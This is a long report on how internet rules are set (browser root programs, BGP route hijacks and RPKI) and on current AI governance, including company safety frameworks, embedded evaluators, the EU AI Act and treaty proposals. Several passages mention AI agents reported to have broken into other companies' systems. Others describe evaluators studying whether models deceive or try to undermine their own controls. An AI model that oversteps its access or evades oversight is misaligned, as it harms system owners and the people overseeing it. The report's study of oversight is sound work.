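Browser makers and certificate issuers agree on baseline rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association founded in 2005. A proposal needs support from two thirds of the issuers voting and more than half of the browser makers voting. The rules have no legal force, but browser makers remove issuers that do not follow them.

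In 2019 the issuers voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. Shorter lives limit the harm from a stolen key but require more frequent renewals. A few months later Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days, and the other main browsers followed. Issuers had to comply, because few websites would buy a certificate that failed on an iPhone. When the forum voted in April 2025 to reduce the limit to 47 days by March 2029, no issuer voted against it.

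Browser makers also set their own requirements. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, will stop trusting an issuer's root key for websites once the key is more than 15 years old, according to its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*. Chrome will allow each issuer only two active roots from September 2027, and DigiCert, a large issuer, has had to reorganise its certificates to comply. Google consults issuers on some ideas before making them compulsory, but issuers have no vote on Chrome's policy. Issuers' comments helped shape a limit on how long a root can stay in Chrome's store, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*.

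### Two issuers lose Chrome's trust

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google had lost confidence in both companies after what it called "patterns of concerning behavior" (quoted in Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*). Under Chrome's policy, an issuer must provide value to users "that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion", according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025).

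Chrome blocked certificates that the two companies issued after 31 July 2025 but kept accepting earlier ones. A website could therefore put off switching issuers by up to 398 days if it renewed just before the deadline, but Google pointed out that it would eventually have to switch.

Chrome's refusal to trust a certificate issuer resembles a port's refusal to admit a substandard ship. Chrome is the most widely used browser, so an issuer shut out of it loses most of its market, much as a tanker owner barred from American ports would lose the American oil trade. But a port inspector applies treaty rules under public law, and the shipowner can usually appeal. Google applies its own policy, and its decision takes effect in every country at once. A website that used the issuer can also replace its certificate in minutes, often free of charge, whereas a shipowner has to repair the ship.

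Users can also override the root store, whereas a shipowner cannot override a port's requirements. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Chrome accepts certificates that a user or employer has added to the computer's list. In 2019 Kazakhstan tried to use this exception to intercept web traffic by telling people to install a government certificate. Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate even on computers whose owners had installed it. Three American companies had defeated a government's policy inside its own territory. Many security specialists welcomed the result, but no treaty or court had authorised the companies to block the certificate.

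Governments with large markets can constrain browser makers. A 2024 EU regulation requires browsers to recognise certificates from issuers that European governments supervise, though browsers can still take precautions over a security breach.

### How a network can claim another's addresses

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach, and a router normally accepts what its neighbours announce. If two announcements overlap, it follows the one for the smaller block.

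On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them as its own. Its provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on. Routers elsewhere gave the smaller block priority, so for about two hours traffic to YouTube from around the world went to Pakistan instead, as IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* recounts.

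The main defence is a voluntary system called Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the networks that may announce it. Other operators can then check announcements against these records and reject any that conflict, but the records protect the address holder only if operators do this.

| Share covered by a valid record | September 2025 | September 2026 |
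|---|---|---|
| **All routes** | 54.0% | 70.3% |
| **IPv4 addresses worldwide** | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| **IPv4 addresses outside China** | 58.0% | 63.2% |
| **IPv4 addresses in China** | 3.7% | 83.0% |

Much of the global rise came from China, according to IPinfo's figures, whose address counts cover only IPv4, the older and still common type. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* traces the change to China's national registry, which began publishing records for the main carriers in April 2026. The records stayed optional in the global system, but a few large organisations could cover most of a country within months.

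Fewer operators check the records than publish them. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, reports that in February only 26.6 percent of measurement points worldwide were behind networks that rejected invalid routes. Publishing a record takes little effort and protects the publisher, while checking mainly protects others, and a mistake can cut off an operator's own customers.

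Even so, invalid routes seldom travel far. Public monitoring projects collect routes from several hundred points, and IPinfo found that a typical valid route appears at 596 of them and a typical invalid one at two. Some invalid routes are probably local errors that would not have spread anyway, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of rejecting them. But when a large carrier rejects an invalid route, it also protects the smaller networks that depend on that carrier. Sparkle, one of the internet's core carriers, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, according to IPinfo.

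These records cover only the network where a route starts, so an attacker can still forge a route that appears to start at the rightful network. A newer kind of record helps detect such forgeries, but only about 0.5 percent of networks had one in early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

### The American attempt to require action

In June 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed its first routing-security duties for broadband providers. The agency's chair cited evidence from the defence and justice departments that China Telecom had misrouted American traffic at least six times (FCC, 2024).

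The FCC's *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024) proposed only that every provider write a plan for using RPKI, and that nine of the largest file their plans and send quarterly data. It set no industry-wide deadline for protecting routes or rejecting invalid ones. All five commissioners supported it.

An opposing industry group warned that "more prescriptive operational mandates" could follow, according to Communications Daily (2024). The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, also objected, arguing in *The US FCC Signals a Dangerous New Course on BGP Security* that regulation could slow progress already under way and burden small providers.

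The proposal relied mainly on the FCC's power to regulate broadband as a telecommunications service. In January 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the order that had classified broadband that way, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) explains. The groups defending the order did not appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Public Knowledge's *Public Interest Groups Decline To Seek Supreme Court Review*. The FCC has not issued a final rule on routing, though it does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

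Under new leadership, the FCC also rescinded a broader set of security requirements in November 2025. It had introduced them that January, after hackers linked to China broke into at least eight American communications companies. The agency called the requirements unlawful and ineffective, and said carriers had agreed to improve security voluntarily, according to the Federal Register (2025). But the FCC still issues some binding rules. In June 2026 it required basic protections for emergency alert systems and updated its security rules for undersea cables, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026).

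North America now has the highest rate of checking of any region APNIC lists, at 61.3 percent. This partly supports the Internet Society's view that operators would improve without a mandate, although the threat of one may have encouraged them.

### Faster rules, fewer votes

Chrome gave two months' notice before it stopped trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. The first cut in certificate lifetimes took effect eleven months after the CA/Browser Forum's 2025 vote, whereas a SOLAS amendment needs at least eighteen months from adoption. Internet engineers have long preferred to work this way. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of the internet's basic protocols to "rough consensus and running code", while a rival model from a formal standards process lost out.

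Most governments had no vote on these rules. EU members voted on the Cyber Resilience Act, but countries outside the EU that make the devices could only comment on the draft through the World Trade Organization. Governments themselves have no vote in the CA/Browser Forum, although state-owned certificate issuers can join. At IMO, by contrast, Tuvalu's vote on whether to adopt an amendment counts as much as that of the United States.

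The benefits also depend on commercial decisions. A manufacturer may sell its more secure model everywhere because making two versions costs more, but British and EU law do not require it to sell that model in Kenya or Peru.

Governments that reject the browsers' decisions can set up alternatives, but these can be harder to use. When sanctions stopped some Russian websites from renewing their certificates in 2022, Russia's digital ministry created its own issuer. The main foreign browsers do not trust it by default, so to use those websites without warnings, people must use a Russian browser or install the ministry's certificate themselves.

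## AI rules today: which are voluntary and which bind

AI developers write most of the detailed safety rules for their own models and decide how closely outsiders may check them. But EU law has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a California law covering the largest developers took effect in January 2026.

### Promises that companies can change

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their time.) Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that explained what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. At least twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025.

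The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and could rewrite them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

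Nuclear suppliers had a similar problem until the Non-Proliferation Treaty required all its parties to make inspection a condition of sale. AI developers have no such common rule.

Governments have added voluntary arrangements of their own. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire about how companies follow the code. It published the first answers that April, but it does not check them. Several governments have also set up AI safety or security institutes. These test models together through an international network, which cannot require a company to hand over a model.

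Other international texts have wide support but little force. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) describes the OECD's 2019 recommendation as the first intergovernmental document on AI. The OECD's 38 members and eight other countries adopted it. 193 countries back UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, the same number as belong to ICAO. Both recommendations are political commitments, much like ICAO's Recommended Practices but far less precise.

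The most recent voluntary commitment is an accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

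The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it more accurately in its headline. The White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but there is no timetable like the one IMO set for its code on autonomous ships.

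### Outside evaluators as voluntary audits

Some AI companies now let outsiders examine how they work, as some governments did when ICAO's and IMO's audits were voluntary. In February and March 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, studied the risk that AI agents used inside companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the participants. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and could leave through a "silent exit option".

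Like ICAO's first assessments, this exercise covered only volunteers. METR has tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement, according to its guide *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But tests of a released model cannot show what a company does with its unreleased models.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar pledge. The resulting agreements differ greatly from a compulsory audit in who chooses the auditor, what the company can redact, and who can end the arrangement.

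Anthropic chose its own evaluators. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

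Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, although companies let it use their models free of charge. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges doubts METR's independence and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.

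Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories the two defined beforehand, but Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depend on the missing material.

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

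Two weeks earlier METR had published a different review under weaker terms, which let Anthropic redact any part or block publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But the three reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report and had not seen the wider evidence. METR could learn much more from its later access, which meant there was much more for Anthropic to remove, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is.

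The deeper access also led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The review gave readers a second opinion that Anthropic's report alone did not, though they still cannot check much of what that opinion is based on.

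No law requires Anthropic to continue its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot opt out of supervision. A month before the terms came out, Gyges objected that Anthropic would be able to revoke any authority METR had. Anthropic has some reason to keep the arrangement, because ending it would attract attention.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each has its own agreed scope, and the pilots that two of them have described will end automatically:

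- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Apollo Research** has six people and four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed to let it explain the limits of its work publicly.

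Apollo soon used that right. Alex Meinke, its head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

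Many researchers had already told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the work, since "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which is less demanding than Altman's promise, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

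ICAO avoids such disputes by using the same agreement and list of questions for every government. AI evaluators have no standard agreement or list of questions. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could test. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

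More voluntary assessments could help fill this gap if evaluators publish their methods. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### How the EU's voluntary code supports a binding law

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies directly, and member states don't each have to pass their own law first. It also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Most treaties, by contrast, bind governments, which then have to regulate companies.

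The act has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. A company shows that it complies in several steps:

1. **Find out which duties apply.** Every maker of a general-purpose model has some. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level.
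2. **Meet the basic duties.** The company documents the model, gives information to businesses that build on it, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training data. There are some exemptions for open-source models.
3. **Meet the extra duties for systemic risk.** The company tests the model, assesses and reduces the risks, reports serious incidents and protects the model against theft.
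4. **Choose how to prove it.** The company can follow the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in August 2025. If it refuses, it has to show the Commission another adequate method.
5. **Move to technical standards when they exist.** Once the EU recognises a "harmonised standard", a company that follows it gains a legal presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers.

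The code spells out the act's general requirements. For a model with systemic risk, a company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on the model before release. It has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and fifteen days to report one that seriously harms someone's health. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless a similar model has already proved safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

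Most of the large Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies have the same duties under the act as everyone else, but they have to prove compliance in some other way for the parts they did not sign.

The code therefore works more like the standard behind Britain's password rule than like shipping's safety management code, which is itself compulsory. The EU passed the law first and asked for the code to explain it, so the law did not develop from the code.

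The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can be fined for refusing access, unlike under the agreements with METR and Apollo. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

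The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. One reason was that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards. Voluntary standards can delay a binding rule if companies need them to comply.

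### State laws and the proposals in Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

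The law gives legal force to a promise companies made in Seoul. This resembles incorporation by reference, the method that made IMO's codes compulsory, except that IMO's members decide what a shipping code requires, whereas each AI developer writes its own framework. California can punish a developer for violating its current framework, but the developer may weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Legislators also dropped a plan to require yearly outside audits from 2030.

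New York's comparable law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Other state laws cover particular uses of AI. Illinois, for instance, has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and Texas has banned developing AI intended to encourage self-harm or crime.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws still bind companies unless a court or Congress overrides them.

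Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, although three proposals were pending in early December 2026. To become law, any of them would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and the administration has said it opposes "robust regulation".

### A treaty without ratifications and a panel without powers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, governments can apply the convention's duties directly or choose other suitable measures. The convention contains no technical rules for frontier models, and its parties would report to one another but would not be inspected.

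According to Golpayegani and colleagues, eighteen countries and the EU had signed the convention by March 2026, but none had ratified it, so it was not yet binding. It takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe members. The United States signed in 2024, under President Biden. Countries also signed the first SOLAS convention, but it never entered into force.

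In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly "global dialogue" among governments and other participants. Governments did not have to ratify either one, because neither creates any duties. The panel summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. It could help governments agree on the facts, as voluntary assessments did in aviation. But ICAO's assessors visited the regulators they judged, whereas the UN panel has no right to enter a company or demand its data.

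### Which of the older mechanisms AI has

Most binding AI rules apply to companies under EU or state law and create no duty for other governments, which is their main difference from the rules for aircraft and ships.

| | Company promises and outside evaluators | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's frontier law | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joining** | Voluntary | Automatic for companies that offer a model in the EU | Automatic for developers above the thresholds | Voluntary for each state |
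| **Following the technical rules** | Each company writes its own and can change them | Duties bind; the code of practice is optional | Companies must follow a framework they write themselves | General duties only, and only after ratification and entry into force |
| **Being inspected** | By invitation, on negotiated terms | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Companies report to the state; no routine inspection | States report to one another |
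| **Consequence for failure** | Mainly bad publicity | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover; withdrawal from the market | Up to $1 million for each violation | Discussion among the parties |

AI regulation has copied control of market access more fully than any other mechanism from the older industries. The Commission can keep a model out of the EU much as a port state can refuse a ship, so a developer in California has to decide whether European customers are worth the cost of complying. The EU also has a version of tacit acceptance. The Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic risk, and no individual member state can opt out. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if they extend the deadline.

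AI has no international equivalent of either mechanism. No treaty in force contains technical rules for AI that can be updated unless enough governments object, and nobody audits governments on how well they supervise AI companies. The most advanced AI chips are also generally sold without safety conditions, although a few companies make nearly all of them. The United States restricts exports of these chips, mainly to keep them from military rivals. It does not generally require buyers to accept safety inspections of the models they train, though it once required reactor buyers to accept inspections.

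Rules enforced through market access have a further limit with AI, because a developer can benefit from a model before selling it, whereas a ship earns nothing until it reaches a port. METR's November assessment concerned this kind of internal use, in which AI speeds up the developer's own research. The EU's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the act's preamble suggests that some purely internal uses fall outside them. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the developers make those assessments themselves.

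## Proposals to copy these regimes for AI, and the objections

Researchers have proposed several international bodies to check how well governments supervise AI companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out the most developed design. They call it jurisdictional certification, because their International AI Organization would certify countries and leave national regulators to supervise companies. It would cover civilian AI only, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. It would work like this:

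1. **Agree minimum standards.** The organisation would write them with national regulators, companies and academics.
2. **License at home.** Each country would license models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to refuse unlicensed companies and projects.
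3. **Certify the country.** The organisation would check that national law contains the standards and that the regulator can enforce them. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it.
4. **Restrict trade.** Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.
5. **Make the restrictions a condition.** In a stronger version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to earn certification.

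The fifth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing an offender takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. If the punishment is already in national law, a government has to make an effort to let an offender off. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch and might collapse if a country with a large market left.

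They borrow from three organisations:

- **ICAO** supplies the audit of a national regulator, which other countries can act on. The American FAA does so when it limits flights from countries that fall below ICAO's standards.
- **IMO** also audits governments and helps those that fall short, while other countries impose the penalties in their own ports.
- **The Financial Action Task Force (FATF)**, which the G7 set up to fight money laundering, supplies a test of results. It asks whether a country achieves 11 defined outcomes, as well as whether it has the right laws, and puts weak performers on a "grey" or "black" list.

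The import ban would be harsher than the aviation rule it copies, because the FAA's lower rating only stops a country's airlines from adding flights. It would also be harder to apply than port inspections of ships, because a customs officer cannot tell from a brake pad which country's AI helped design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Their scheme would not need a treaty. The organisation could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and companies. Without a treaty, its standards would not bind any state under international law. Members would instead enforce them through their own trade laws, much as American law first required double hulls.

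As evidence that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. These totals do not isolate ICAO's effect. Trager and colleagues also report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

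Since 2023, governments have adopted some similar measures but not the design itself. The EU can exclude a model from its market, and both EU and Californian law use computing thresholds. This is weak evidence of the proposal's influence, since the European Commission had published its draft AI law in 2021. American chip export controls do not depend on certification. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The paper favours a UN-centred system and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. A scheme that withheld chips from uncertified countries would probably face the same criticism.

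Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes access to the most advanced chips the main incentive. An International AI Agency would certify national oversight, and under a separate Secure Chips Agreement only countries with certified oversight could import these chips. Nuclear safeguards also began as a condition of supply. The agency would start by testing models and developing the existing network of safety institutes. It would then agree safeguards at AI summits, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades.

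### What would make a voluntary step binding

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a conditional pause. Some developers already voluntarily let government safety institutes test their models. The paper recommends that governments now add security and governance audits, make cloud companies check who their customers are, and require companies to report harm. Much of this first stage would therefore be national law.

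They think an international agreement may have to wait until the public and policymakers see AI as more dangerous, perhaps after it has caused concrete harm, which is one reason they want incident reports early. Under the treaty, public bodies would test every model above a computing threshold during its development. If these bodies found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused.

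*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws more heavily on nuclear safeguards. Voluntary customer checks and openness about computing power would "build alignment before formal treaties emerge". A binding regime would then limit chip production, license buyers and keep a worldwide register of chips. Inspectors would compare the register with factory output, customs records and the chips they found in data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not expect voluntary measures to be enough, because companies and governments have too much to gain by breaking them.

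Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a measure that would not need a treaty. Each AI system would have a standard computer-readable label listing its intended use, known limitations, bias test results, energy consumption and data sources. Developers could adopt the label voluntarily until a government refused to buy systems without it. Software bills of materials, which list a program's components, spread in this way after an American executive order and later purchasing rules.

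A digital signature on the label would show that nobody had altered the figures, but not that the developer had tested the system honestly. Wasi and colleagues would let independent auditors repeat the tests. A government can introduce a purchasing rule quickly, but it can withdraw the rule without asking anyone else.

| Proposal | What comes first | What would start the binding stage | Whom it would bind |
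|---|---|---|---|
| **Trager and colleagues** | Countries set up regulators and agree standards | Certified countries' trade laws take effect | Companies that trade with those countries |
| **Scholefield and colleagues** | Voluntary tests, then national rules on audits and reporting | Political support for a treaty; under it, a finding of unacceptable risk starts a pause | States that join |
| **Al Ramiah and colleagues** | Voluntary customer checks and openness about computing power | Governments agree on a treaty | States, and through them chip and cloud companies |
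| **Wasi and colleagues** | Developers publish labels | A government makes the label a condition of purchase, or a regulator requires it | Suppliers and regulated companies |

### Eighteen doublings

IMO gave its code for autonomous ships a timetable, but AI may change too quickly for a similar one to work. The code has applied voluntarily since July 2026 and should become binding in January 2032, 66 months later. In November 2026 METR reported that AI "time horizons" on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If that trend lasted for the whole voluntary phase:

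**66 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 18 doublings, and 2¹⁸ ≈ 262,000**

METR puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. Multiplying 27 hours by 262,000 gives about 7 million hours, or 3,500 years of full-time work. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the trend could slow long before then. Even six doublings, which would take less than two years, would mean a 64-fold increase.

Other procedures would allow fewer doublings:

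| Procedure | Months | Doublings at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| **A new ICAO Standard becomes effective after adoption, unless the Council sets a longer period** | 3 | 0.8 |
| **The Chernobyl convention on early notification enters into force after the accident** | 6 | 1.7 |
| **A SOLAS amendment takes effect after adoption, at the earliest** | 18 | 5 |
| **The autonomous ships code goes from voluntary to binding, as planned** | 66 | 18 |

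These periods start at different points, and the first and third leave out the time spent on drafting, but an AI treaty with opt-out amendment could still keep up better than one that needed new ratifications for every change. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice to review computing thresholds as often as every couple of months. Shipping's tacit acceptance would be too slow for that, but aviation's procedure comes close. Either procedure would require governments to ratify a treaty first and then vote for each change, and opponents of shipping's Net-Zero Framework prevented the vote on it.

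Supporters of a treaty can point out that governments sometimes negotiate quickly. They negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month in 1944 and, working from existing guidelines, the first two Chernobyl conventions in four weeks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement so that governments would have a text ready in a crisis. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and restricts some research. The Chernobyl conventions required far less of governments, so the speed of those negotiations is poor evidence that states would accept such a ban as quickly.

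### No agreed test of a safe model

The IMO could make its safety management code compulsory because the code was already written. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not "act as a 'certification' function". Rewording a question can change a model's score, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. And a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

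Researchers also disagree about whether regulators should have to show that a model is dangerous or developers should have to show that it is safe. Those who would put the burden on developers admit that nobody can yet fully prove that a model is safe. Even the simplest rule, a limit on computation, has no agreed level. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to start regulating at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

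Jurisdictional certification partly avoids this problem because it examines regulators. An AI organisation could check a country's laws, staff and inspections, as ICAO does, before anyone had agreed on how to test a model. But ICAO's results show the weakness of this approach, since countries have improved more at setting up a regulator than at getting it to fix faults.

Some rules for companies do not depend on a test of safety. For example, AI regulators could adapt the audits of security and risk management that other dangerous industries already have. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models in use, finds aviation most helpful as a model for reporting incidents. It cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to keep incident reports separate from legal liability and have independent bodies investigate them. Companies would then have less reason to hide a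 failure.

### Models can be copied, but chips can be counted

A trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original, so a stolen or openly released model can spread to countries with no certified regulator. Licensing rules can require developers to protect their models better against theft, but regulators cannot recall a model once it has been copied.

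Supporters of computing controls would therefore act before a dangerous model exists. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Belfield compares this supply chain with that of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, each of which has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip register to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and monitoring electricity use to environmental sampling. Inspectors can also count chips exactly, which they cannot do with the plutonium in a large reprocessing plant.

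Scher and colleagues' draft shows how a count could support a limit on training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Suppose that each of those chips performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To break the ban, a hidden set of 16 would need:

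**10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years**

But the same 16 chips would exceed the lower threshold in about two weeks. Inspectors would need another way to detect unapproved training at that level, and to find people who had linked several small sets of chips together.

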